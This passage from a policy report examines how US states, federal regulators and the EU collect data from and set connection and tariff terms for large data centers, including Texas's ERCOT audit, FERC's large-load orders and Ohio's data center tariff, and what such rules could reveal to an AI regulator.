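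A rough calculation shows why a company would take the second request more seriously. A day of computing at the 300-megawatt site in the earlier example is worth $9.6 million. If the site had been ready to run at full power on August 3 but had to wait until the commission's meeting on December 17, it would have lost 136 days of computing, worth about $1.3 billion. Real sites start with a small part of their final demand, so their losses would be much lower, but even a tenth of that sum is far more than the cost of filling in a form about water.

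But the two inquiries treat companies that do not reply differently. ERCOT said it would disqualify a large load from Batch Zero for failing or ignoring the eligibility check. For the community impact review, it said only that a confidential version of its report would name the projects that did not respond. Abbott threatened denial in his letter for failing to comply with the audit as a whole, so the commission may still impose that penalty for ignoring the review. The threat is weakest against projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, because utilities never stopped connecting them.

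The audit also covers only sites that have not been energized, so it cannot reach data centers that are already running. Once a site is approved, ERCOT loses the threat that made the owner cooperate. A state that wanted regular information would have to make reporting a condition of connection, with a penalty that applies for as long as the site operates. Rains called Abbott the outgoing governor, and a successor could easily drop the questions he added.

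A governor might be able to use the same method to ask about AI. The form could ask for the number and type of chips, the company that will control them, and whether anyone plans a very large training run. Chip counts have some bearing on the grid, since training can make a site's demand swing sharply. A developer would have a much better case for refusing to provide the results of a model's safety tests, which have no bearing on the grid. ERCOT would also struggle to check the answers. Its staff can compare a deed or a substation contract with a building site, but they couldn't tell from the substation whether a count of AI chips was true.

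What a company tells the grid operator can weaken the claims it makes to other public bodies. A business that wants a tax abatement usually has to argue that its project would not go ahead without one. The National Law Review's *The "But For" Dilemma* (2026) warned in March that the proposed connection rule, which required early financial commitments and site control, would make that argument harder. A developer that has told ERCOT it has the land, the builders and the money cannot easily tell a county that it is still undecided. An AI regulator could use disclosures to ERCOT in a similar way, if the law let it compare what a company had told each agency.

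### Routine reporting in Europe and the United States

The European Union requires regular reports from old and new data centers alike. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in the details apply to any data center whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, which is enough for a few hundred AI chips and is one-fiftieth of the lower threshold in the Texas audit. By May 15 each year, the operator must report the previous year's figures, including total energy use, the part used by computing equipment, water, reused heat, renewable power, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt.

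The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, but must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Each member state sets its own penalties. The scheme is meant to improve efficiency, and none of its fields separates AI from other computing.

US reporting is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, announced a voluntary pilot survey. It covers 196 data center operators in Texas, Washington state, northern Virginia and the District of Columbia, and includes questions about energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. After a joint letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, the agency's head told Warren that the EIA would conduct a second survey, asking more sites about their size, computing equipment and behind-the-meter generation. The agency also intended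 to make a national survey mandatory but had set no date.

In June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require data centers to report their electricity use. Under the plan, which Maksimov set out in *Information Is Power*, the EIA would run a mandatory survey of facilities whose main purpose is to house computing equipment. AI data centers would report the electricity used for training separately from the electricity used for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Maksimov also wants NERC's reliability standards to apply to large loads, which would give grid operators models of each site and live data on its demand.

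| | Texas audit | EU scheme | EIA pilot | ARI proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size threshold | 25 MW for the community questions, 75 MW for the eligibility check; only sites not yet energized | 500 kW of computing equipment | 196 operators in three regions | No figure given |
| Main data | Ownership, power, water, public money, community effects | Energy, water, heat, renewable power, server capacity, data traffic | Energy sources, electricity use, servers, cooling | Energy by type of equipment, on-site generation, efficiency, training and inference |
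| Frequency | Once | Every year | Pilot, with a second survey planned | Regular; no interval given |
| Confidentiality | Only a confidential version names projects that do not respond | Site figures confidential, national totals public | Depends on the pledge given to respondents | EIA could anonymize and combine data before release |
| Penalty | Disqualification from Batch Zero, or denial of a connection | Set by each member state | None | None specified |

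Existing law might provide the penalty that the ARI proposal lacks. In *2025 EIA Data RFI*, a presentation by ERCOT's compliance staff, Herrera (2025) noted that federal law requires ERCOT to answer the EIA's data requests and allows civil penalties if it does not. A mandatory survey of data centers could presumably rely on the same law.

Maksimov argues that reporting training and inference separately would help operators run the grid. Demand during training can jump or fall in under a second, while demand from inference is steadier and follows the number of users over the day. A grid operator that knows the mix at a site can keep the right amount of generation in reserve. Maksimov also points out that companies now publish little of this data. In a 2024 review of thirteen large operators, only Google disclosed the electricity used by its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported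 their data centers separately from the rest of the business. Outsiders have had to guess, and their estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

Electricity use would be hard to split between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the answers is the same operation as inference, so a company could count that electricity under either heading, and its choice might change the totals a great deal. The survey would need to define how to classify this electricity, as well as the electricity used to test models and generate training data. A landlord who rents space to AI companies may not know the split and would have to get it from the tenants.

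### What one filing could reveal

The following is an invented filing for a 300-megawatt data center that has been open for a year. It combines fields from all of these schemes.

| Field | Invented entry | Who asks for it | What a reader could infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership and customer | A project company owned by an investment fund; an AI developer leases the site | Texas | Which AI company uses it |
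| Peak demand | 300 MW | Texas | Room for about 200,000 AI chips |
| Electricity used in the year | 2.23 million MWh | EU, EIA, ARI | An average of 255 MW |
| Part used by computing equipment | 1.86 million MWh | EU, ARI | About a sixth went to cooling and other overhead |
| Backup generators | 150 MW of diesel | Texas, ARI | Half the site could keep running in an outage |
| Share used for training | 60% | ARI only | 1.34 million MWh for training |

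A reader could first calculate the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Here it is 255 ÷ 300 = 0.85, so the machines were busy most of the time. That fits AI training, but a popular chatbot or a bitcoin mine could produce the same number. Without the lease or the training share, the electricity figures would not show that the site was used for AI.

The training share allows a rough estimate of how much computing went into training. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 1.34 million megawatt-hours provides about 890 million hours of chip time. An H100, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022, performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this site could have trained about a dozen models near that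 threshold in the year. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, which would raise the estimate.

This would show an inspector that the site deserves attention, but not what the company did there. A single 100-day run using the full 300 megawatts takes 720,000 megawatt-hours, a little over half of the training total. The filing would look the same whether the company had done one such run and some experiments or had trained several hundred small models. The inspector would also miss a run spread over several sites, unless they could match the filings.

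Annual figures arrive too late to stop a training run. Under the European deadline, a run that began on January 1, 2027 and ended in April would first appear in a report in May 2028. By then the company could have released the model and trained its successor. More frequent meter readings can reveal more about a site's activity, but no scheme in the comparison would give them to an AI regulator.

The Texas audit collects projections before a site opens, so an inspector would learn about the data center early, perhaps a year or more before any training began. But the developer could change tenants or replace the chips after connecting, and the audit includes no later report that would show the change.

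### Confidentiality and security

Companies treat detailed electricity figures as trade secrets. A competitor who knew what share of a site's electricity went to training could estimate how much an AI company spends on new models, and a sudden increase in that share might reveal that a major release was coming. A list of each site's power lines, backup generators and cooling systems could also help someone plan an attack. These concerns apply to much of what Texas now collects, which is why Senate Bill 6 restricts who may see it.

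The cryptocurrency industry has already used the confidentiality argument to stop a federal survey. In early 2024 the EIA ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual period for public comment. The Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the survey would force them to disclose confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey that February. The EIA settled within days, dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about procedure, so a survey ordered by Congress would be easier to defend.

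Maksimov answers the confidentiality objection by arguing that the EIA can anonymize responses and combine them before publication. That works well for a national total, but less well where a few companies own most of the large sites. If a state has only two AI developers, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies withhold such totals to prevent this, which would leave gaps in the regions with the largest AI sites. Publishing a year late would make the figures less useful to competitors but not to researchers who study long-term demand.

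Maksimov also compares the present with the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government relied on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not tell the public how severe the shortage was. Congress responded by creating agencies with the power to demand data. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that energy use is a private matter, but it does not show how much detail about a company's computing the government needs.

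Under all of the proposed safeguards, the government could still hold figures for each site and publish only totals. An AI regulator would need permission to use the site figures, which may be hard to get. US law allows a statistical agency to collect information under a pledge to use it only for statistical purposes, and forbids using that information to regulate or penalize the company that supplied it. If the EIA gave data centers that pledge, companies would have less reason to resist the survey, but the agency could not share a filing like the hypothetical one above with an AI safety inspector. Congress would have to decide whether the data can be used for regulation before the EIA begins collecting it.

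## US federal orders on connecting large loads

Outside Texas, connecting a data center to the grid is partly a federal matter, but FERC has standard connection rules only for power plants. The Trump administration wanted to fill that gap, mainly so that AI data centers could connect sooner.

### From one national rule to six separate orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for a national rule on connecting large loads. According to White & Case, he asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over these connections and relied on section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule that FERC must then consider. The proposal would have standardized applications and contracts for loads above 20 megawatts. Engineers would have studied a data center together with any new power plant beside it, because the pair might need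 fewer new lines than either would alone. Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site generators, says in its post *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* that customers who agreed to curtailment, or to run their own generators on request, would have received their study results in 60 days.

FERC was already addressing a narrower problem in PJM, whose tariff did not clearly explain how a power plant could supply a data center on its own side of the grid connection. On December 18, 2025, FERC found the tariff "unjust and unreasonable", the legal finding that allows it to order changes. It told PJM to create three new kinds of transmission service for co-located loads and to revise its rules on generation behind the meter. PJM had written those rules for small installations such as rooftop solar. FERC worried that a large data center would draw power from the grid whenever its own plant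 failed, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

In January 2026, FERC approved a new process in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) for new loads of at least 50 megawatts on lines above 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 megawatts on lower-voltage lines. SPP may require up to three extra studies. Once a site is running, it must send live data on its demand, give the transmission operator a way to disconnect it remotely, and change its demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told otherwise. At that rate, a 300-megawatt data center would take 15 minutes to go from idle to full power. Demand from a large training run can swing much faster, so the owner would need to smooth it with batteries or with software that keeps the chips busy.

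On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to PJM, SPP and the grid operators for California, New York, New England and a large part of the Midwest, instead of a national rule. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said separate orders would be quicker than a rulemaking, according to the law firm Linklaters. The six regions account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). The orders do not cover Texas or utilities that do not belong to a regional grid operator, which include most utilities in the Southeast.

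Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had not gone as far as the administration wanted but had put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not find their own (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

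### The five issues

Each grid operator had 60 days to defend its existing tariff or explain how to fix it. FERC grouped its concerns into five categories.

| Issue | What FERC suggested |
| --- | --- |
| Applications and studies | A definition of large load, financial commitments that rise as a project advances, study results in 60 to 90 days, and consideration of equipment that gets more capacity from existing lines |
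| Costs | Public data on the upgrades that large loads need, and agreements that protect other transmission customers if a load never arrives |
| Co-location and generation behind the meter | Clear prices and terms; FERC is handling this separately for PJM |
| Flexible loads | Temporary and permanent services for customers willing to limit what they draw |
| Generators that serve a nearby large load | A process for studying the generator and the load together |

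FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) sets out the agency's reasoning for PJM, the largest region. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts on a line above 69 kilovolts. That would leave out many sites that Wright's 20-megawatt threshold would have covered. But the definition would count all the demand at a site, even across several grid connections, so a developer could not avoid it by adding a second substation.

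The order would also give PJM much more information about each data center. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require hourly forecasts, live telemetry or monitoring equipment fast enough to catch sudden swings. It also asked why the tariff did not require that PJM be able to disconnect a large load remotely, at the customer's expense and under stated conditions such as an emergency. FERC wanted these duties written into a standard service agreement, because PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them.

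Some of the information would be public, unlike most of what Texas collects. FERC suggested that PJM post the total large load planned in each zone and, for each request, the type and estimated cost of the upgrades it would need. An outsider might then learn that one request required a new substation and a high-voltage line, but would not learn the customer's name or what it planned to compute.

### What the grid operators proposed

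The responses were due on August 17, 2026, but FERC had offered to pause the proceedings for up to 90 days if an operator was developing its own proposal. A 90-day pause from that deadline would have ended on Sunday, November 15, and the major operators filed their proposals the next day (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Most of them therefore seem to have sought the pause in August rather than answered in full.

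PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. That is at least four times as long as FERC had suggested for studying a load, although PJM's review would also settle the power plants' requests. The other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer information about costs. FERC normally has 60 days to rule on tariff changes that a grid operator proposes itself, so its decisions would come around mid-January 2027.

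FERC had already rejected most of a related PJM plan on October 9. PJM had asked to connect new data centers that did not bring matching generation, on condition that they lost power first in a shortage. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). It kept two small pieces of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Ten days before the ruling, FERC had frozen PJM's emergency auction to obtain power for data centers.

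### Connecting sooner in return for interruptions

Non-firm service is possible because the grid is short of capacity only in the most strained hours of the year. A site that accepts interruptions in those hours can connect before grid upgrades are finished.

FERC's December order gave co-located customers in PJM three versions of this arrangement. Interim service is non-firm and lasts until the upgrades for full service are complete. Firm contract demand guarantees service only up to a fixed number of megawatts. Non-firm contract demand lets the customer use the grid only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. PJM does not have to plan generation for a non-firm customer, so that customer does not pay for generating capacity.

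A 300-megawatt data center beside a power plant might have a firm contract for 100 megawatts from the grid. If the plant fails, an automatic protection system must hold the site's grid use at 100 megawatts, and the owner must get the other 200 megawatts from batteries or generators or shut down some of the computers. So PJM doesn't have to build lines for the full 300 megawatts. In its June orders, FERC proposed offering similar services to flexible data centers without a power plant next door.

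SPP's version, which FERC approved on June 5, 2026, is also temporary. A site can use it for at most seven years, a limit meant to push the customer's supplier to arrange permanent power plants and lines. The grid operator therefore loses its right to interrupt the site once the site has firm service.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, published in February 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load could connect on these terms. They took several years of hourly demand data from 22 regions, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below each region's existing seasonal peaks. The country could add 76 gigawatts if the new customers gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, 98 gigawatts if they gave up 0.5%, and 126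 gigawatts if they gave up 1%.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 0.25% is equivalent to about 22 hours without any grid power. The cuts in the study are usually partial and spread over about 85 hours a year, when the new load drops by roughly a quarter on average. An operator could often comply by running the chips more slowly, as Emerald AI did in the British test described earlier.

Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would matter because the average cut lasts only 1.7 hours, so 85 hours of cuts a year means about 50 cuts. If an operator stopped a training run for each one and needed two hours to restart it, the run would lose 85 + (50 × 2) = 185 hours, or about 2% of the year.

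Giving up a little computing for an earlier grid connection is a very good deal for an AI company. In the Texas example, a day of computing at a 300-megawatt site was worth $9.6 million. At that rate, waiting an extra year for the connection would cost about $3.5 billion, while giving up 0.25% of a year's computing would cost about $8.8 million. Even the clumsy method of stopping and restarting would cost only about $74 million.

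For the Duke estimate, Norris and colleagues counted generating capacity but did not model transmission, so an overloaded local line could keep a site waiting even if the region had plenty of power. Their estimate for PJM was about 18 gigawatts at the 0.5% rate, well short of the 30 gigawatts of data center growth that PJM expects. The rest would need new power plants or much deeper cuts.

### Federal transmission and state retail sales

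The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states, and a data center that draws retail electricity from an interstate transmission line involves both.

Wilson and Li summarize four arguments for federal control in Wright's proposal. The first is that connecting a large load is part of providing transmission service, as FERC has long held about connecting power plants. The second is that these connections directly affect wholesale rates. The third is that regulating them would leave the states in charge of retail sales and siting. The fourth is that a request to connect a large load to the transmission system is a request for a service that FERC already regulates.

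In June, FERC claimed less authority over large loads than Wright had proposed. It asserted exclusive authority over the prices and terms of interstate transmission service for these loads. It included the studies done before service begins, because the results determine which upgrades other transmission customers may have to help pay for. FERC declined to decide how far its jurisdiction extends over other aspects of connecting large loads to the grid. The transmission customer is usually the utility that supplies the data center, so most of the new duties would reach the data center through that utility. Wilson and Li think the orders are harder for a state to overturn because they address only grid operators already under FERC's jurisdiction.

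Supporters of state control point out that data centers, like factories and refineries, have long been retail customers. State commissions decide which companies may sell power to them and on what terms, and are accountable to the households that share the grid's costs. When FERC took up co-location in PJM, several parties argued that it should let states regulate data centers that sit behind a power plant's meter or contract directly with a generator. FERC replied that it had exclusive jurisdiction over the plant's own connection to the interstate grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

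FERC's October decision to reject PJM's curtailment plan supports the states' side. The commissioners wrote that the law leaves retail sales to the states alone, a passage quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The decision seems to conflict with the June orders, in which FERC encouraged interruptible service and remote disconnection. The difference is probably that customers choose the June services, which limit their use of the transmission lines, while PJM's plan would have decided which retail customers lost power when generation was short.

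Federal and state governments would face different obstacles if they wanted to use these powers to oversee AI. FERC must ensure that transmission terms are reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. If it let a grid operator refuse one data center because of the AI model it runs and accept an otherwise identical one, the refused company would have an obvious discrimination claim. State legislatures have more freedom because they can restrict where data centers go and set terms for retail service, but a company can avoid one state's strict terms by building in another.

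### The Virginia event and federal reliability rules

On July 10, 2024, 60 data centers in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid, which gave federal regulators a reason to deal with data centers directly. The incident began when a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, as designed, and each attempt caused another brief voltage dip. According to NERC's review, there were six faults in 82 seconds.

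One such dip would probably have had little effect, but many data centers had backup systems that counted the dips and moved the servers off the grid after three within a minute. Some of these systems stayed on backup power until a technician switched them back by hand, so the 1,500 megawatts of demand took hours to return. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, and operators had to take equipment out of service to lower it. No other customers lost power, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the size of the loads.

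NERC has so far worked mainly through the utilities and grid companies it already regulates. It published a study of the risks of large loads in July 2025 and an alert in September with recommendations for studying, connecting and operating them. Companies that receive this kind of alert must report back to NERC, but the recommendations are not binding. In March 2026 NERC published an assessment of the gaps in its standards, and in May it published a draft guideline on reducing the risks.

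The registration criteria and standards due by the end of December 2026 could change this considerably. Federal law lets NERC set reliability standards for users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Once a data center's owner must register, NERC could hold the owner responsible for keeping the data center connected through a voltage dip, without going through a utility. These standards could apply in Texas too, because Congress did not exempt it from this part of the law.

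A NERC standard, like the Texas ride-through rules, would have to serve grid reliability. It might require an AI company to supply an accurate model of how its training runs change electricity demand, but not to test whether the trained AI system was dangerous.

### Emergency orders for backup generators

Separately, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. A company that breaks an environmental rule by obeying such an order is not liable for the violation. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

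In late January 2026, a winter storm threatened power supplies across much of the country. The Department of Energy issued orders covering ERCOT, PJM and Duke Energy's grid in the Carolinas that allowed backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort to avoid blackouts. Power that a data center generated for itself would free the same amount on the grid for other customers. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

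These orders extended federal power by applying in Texas, where FERC has little authority, and by covering equipment on the customer's side of the meter. They also removed the obstacle of emissions limits, which Senate Bill 6 leaves in place because Texas cannot order a site to exceed them.

But the department was trying to obtain more electricity, and a data center on backup power can keep training its models. The law allows an emergency order for a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel, or for "other causes", which a determined secretary might interpret broadly. Even so, the text refers to generating and delivering electricity. Ordering a data center to stop computing while the grid had spare power would require a very broad reading of the law, and the company would almost certainly sue.

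### Faster connections and weaker leverage

Federal policy has reduced leverage over data centers more than it has increased it. The most useful power over a new data center is the ability to delay its connection, and FERC is trying to shorten that delay. Studies involving a regional grid operator now take 6 to 24 months, and FERC wants results within three months. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who had asked it to establish PJM's authority to turn large loads away. FERC said it was considering the same issues in other cases. It also told grid operators to avoid disrupting existing deals, so the new duties may never apply to many sites already under contract.

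In return, grid operators would get better equipment for monitoring and disconnecting data centers. If the commission accepts strong versions of the November proposals, large new sites across six regions could have live telemetry and remotely controlled breakers, and their utilities would have signed agreements to maintain them. An AI regulator would not have to build any of this, but it would need a new law to see the data or to have a breaker opened for any reason other than grid reliability.

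Congress could also offer faster, interruptible connections only to data centers that report their chip counts and largest training runs to an AI regulator. Since a year's delay costs about 400 times as much as a year of small interruptions, many companies would probably agree to report. They would have much less reason to if ordinary connections became almost as fast, which is what FERC is trying to achieve.

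## Large-load tariffs: Ohio and the states that followed

A data center also depends on its utility's tariff, which sets what it pays and for how long. Since 2025 several states have approved special tariffs for very large customers. Regulators mainly want to keep other customers from paying for expensive lines that a utility builds for a data center that never opens.

The best-documented case is AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. In March 2023 it stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio. Peak demand there was about 4,000 megawatts, and contracts already signed would add another 4,400 by 2030, including about 4,000 for data centers. More than 50 customers had asked for a further 30,000 megawatts.

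In 2024, AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for a tariff that would apply only to data centers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group proposed a settlement that would cover any customer above 50 megawatts, but only where AEP Ohio could prove its lines were short of capacity. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate proposed a rival settlement that would cover only data centers above 25 megawatts, wherever they were. On July 9, 2025, the commission chose the second settlement and softened its collateral rule. Walmart (2025) later submitted the full order as evidence in a Florida rate case.

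### What a customer signs

These are the main terms, as the order and AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* give them.

| Term | Rule | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size threshold | New data centers above 25 MW, and expansions of more than 25 MW | Excludes small customers and most existing sites |
| Ramp period | Up to four years, with contracted capacity of at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the final figure | Gives the owner time to fill the building with computers |
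| Contract length | The ramp period plus eight years | Secures income to pay for new lines |
| Minimum payment | Demand charges on up to 85% of contracted capacity, used or not | Discourages developers from reserving more than they need |
| Collateral | Half the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless the customer has high credit ratings and ample cash | Covers a bankruptcy |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, available five years after the ramp ends | Covers an early departure |

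The utility adds together the demand of several small facilities at one location, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting a project, as some have done in New York. A customer can first leave five years after the ramp, when three years remain on its contract. The exit fee is three years of minimum charges, so leaving then saves nothing on those charges.

### The bill for a half-used site

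Utilities charge large customers separately for energy (the total electricity they use) and demand (the highest rate at which they draw it during the month). The minimum applies to demand.

Suppose a data center has finished ramping up, has a contract for 100 megawatts and uses a steady 50. For contracts above 75 megawatts, the minimum is 57.5 megawatts plus every megawatt above 75, up to a cap of 85% of the contract. Here that is 57.5 + 25 = 82.5 megawatts. The customer pays for either this minimum or 85% of its highest demand in the past 11 months, whichever is larger. The second figure is only 42.5 megawatts, so the customer pays for 82.5. The minimum reaches the 85% cap only for contracts above about 117 megawatts, though summaries of the tariff often give it as a flat 85%.

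For illustration, the table assumes a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month and an energy price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The middle column uses a 60% minimum, which AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP, told PJM was in force in Ohio before the new tariff.

| Monthly bill | No minimum | Earlier 60% minimum | Data center tariff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand billed | 50 MW | 60 MW | 82.5 MW |
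| Demand charge | $500,000 | $600,000 | $825,000 |
| Energy, 36,500 MWh | $1,825,000 | $1,825,000 | $1,825,000 |
| Total | $2,325,000 | $2,425,000 | $2,650,000 |

The unused capacity costs this customer $325,000 a month. At the value of computing used in the Texas examples, 50 megawatts of AI chips produce computing worth that much in about five hours, so a working AI company would barely notice the charge. But a developer who has reserved 100 megawatts and found no tenant owes $825,000 a month with no income from the site.

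The collateral is also a serious obstacle for such a developer. Without a ramp period, the site's minimum charges over eight years would total $79.2 million, and the developer would have to post half of that, $39.6 million. The default security in Texas's Batch Zero would be $5 million for a site of the same size.

### From 30 gigawatts to 5.6

AEP Ohio reported the results to the commission in a February 2026 letter, described in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Developers had requested formal studies for about 13,000 of the original 30,000 megawatts, at 36 sites, and had then signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts.

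The first drop is more revealing because developers needed so little to get a study: a specific site, control over the land (an option was enough), a schedule for their demand, and a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. More than half of the list disappeared at that stage, and it is unlikely that many serious projects gave up over $100,000. The second drop came when developers saw the service plans and had to commit money. AEP Ohio said in a press release, quoted in the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), that this had filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects. It probably did, but some of the missing 7,400 megawatts may have been real data centers that went to another state or built their own power supply.

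The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief from a free-market think tank, had warned of this. Manufacturers instead accused AEP Ohio of still inflating its 13-gigawatt forecast by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. They argued that the utility was treating requests as guaranteed demand, which raises the price all customers pay for generating capacity.

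Signed contracts are a far better predictor of where AI computing will grow than the queue. Even the 5,642 megawatts under contract is about 60% of AEP Ohio's peak demand in 2023.

### Who should carry the risk

Consumer advocates argue that a utility recovers the cost of a transmission line over several decades, but a data center might leave after a few years, and households and shops would then pay for a line they never needed. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) contends that the technology companies' settlement would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. The settlement offered a gentler ramp and let customers on the longer contracts leave without a fee after seven or nine years. The terms the advocates won reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they bind a data center for at most 12 years.

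In response, the companies' expert estimated that about 6,400 megawatts of new data centers, paying a 60% minimum for eight years, would guarantee revenue with a present value of $2.1 billion, while a new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion. AEP Ohio replied that it might need three such lines. At $1.2 billion each, they would cost $3.6 billion, more than the roughly $3 billion that even an 85% minimum would guarantee. The dispute over the percentage was therefore largely about how many lines the utility would have to build, and its planners had given the commission only a one-page summary of their studies.

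The companies' main legal objection was discrimination. Ohio law forbids a utility to charge customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions. The companies argued that a steel mill and a data center that each draw 100 megawatts get the same service, and that AEP Ohio had not measured any difference in the cost of supplying them. They cited FERC's refusal to let Basin Electric charge cryptocurrency miners more than other large customers. They also pointed to Indiana, where a sister company of AEP Ohio had agreed to similar terms for all large customers.

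The commission answered that the law allows different treatment if a utility has a reasonable basis for it, and found several. Data centers accounted for nearly all of the growth that required new lines. They run close to full power day and night, so they can't easily move their demand to quieter hours. A fall in demand for computing or a jump in efficiency could also affect all of them at once, whereas a downturn in steel need not affect food processing. The commission noted that Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming had approved separate tariffs for cryptocurrency miners or similar customers. It also agreed with a group of industrial customers that a data center pays the same rates as any other large customer if it forecasts its demand accurately.

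The shared risk is the commission's strongest reason for singling out data centers, since size alone doesn't capture it. Its other reasons would also support a rule based on size, like Indiana's. In *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association feared that utilities would single out other industries next.

### Virginia and Wisconsin

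Dominion, the main utility in the data center region of northern Virginia, based its tariff on how customers use power rather than on their type of business. The proposal, as the research institute EPRI described it before hearings began in September 2025, covered customers with a demand of at least 25 megawatts and a load factor of at least 75%, and bound new ones for 14 years. Virginia's regulators approved a new class for such customers that November. The hypothetical filing in the section on disclosure had a load factor of 85%, so its site would fall within Dominion's class without anyone having to decide whether it was a data center.

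Dominion also generates electricity for its customers, so it proposed two minimums, 85% of contracted demand for power lines and 60% for power plants. AEP Ohio's minimum doesn't have to cover the cost of power plants, because Ohio customers can buy their electricity from competing suppliers.

Wisconsin went further on paying for power plants. In April 2026 its Public Service Commission approved a tariff for "very large customers" of We Energies, the Milwaukee utility. We Energies must bill data centers alone for any new generation needed to serve them, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies asks Wisconsin regulators to ease data center credit standards* (2026). A developer with a credit rating below A- must post cash or a line of credit. We Energies asked the commission to relax that rule because it feared losing investment. Oracle, one of the world's largest software companies, sued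 over the rule, so credit terms can be a problem for established companies as well as speculators. In July the commission refused to change the rule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026).

The tariff left part of the transmission cost unsettled. It required data centers to pay a minimum transmission charge based on their projected use. One commissioner called the charge a "temporary stopgap measure," according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*. We Energies and the American Transmission Company (ATC), an affiliate that owns the lines, then wrote agreements to apply the charge to Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus and asked FERC to approve them.

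Microsoft objected in August 2026. It told FERC that the two affiliates had negotiated the agreements without it, Utility Dive reported. The company said it was willing to pay for the infrastructure it needed, but that the agreements would not stop We Energies from charging households for the same lines, and that large customers might pay twice. It called the early termination fee a windfall for ATC. It also objected to letting the power companies decide the timing of the upgrades, according to Columbia Gorge News, and asked for a settlement judge.

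Consumer advocates, who usually oppose Microsoft in such cases, also asked FERC to halt the plan, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported. ATC and We Energies said the agreements protected other customers. The state commission called the agreements an improvement that still needed work.

Microsoft had by then signed a 15-year service contract with We Energies. Kiefer (2026) reported in *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision* that the contract included a term on power plants that the state commission had already rejected. An inspector who read only the approved tariff could therefore be wrong about what a data center had agreed to.

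### What a tariff offers an AI regulator

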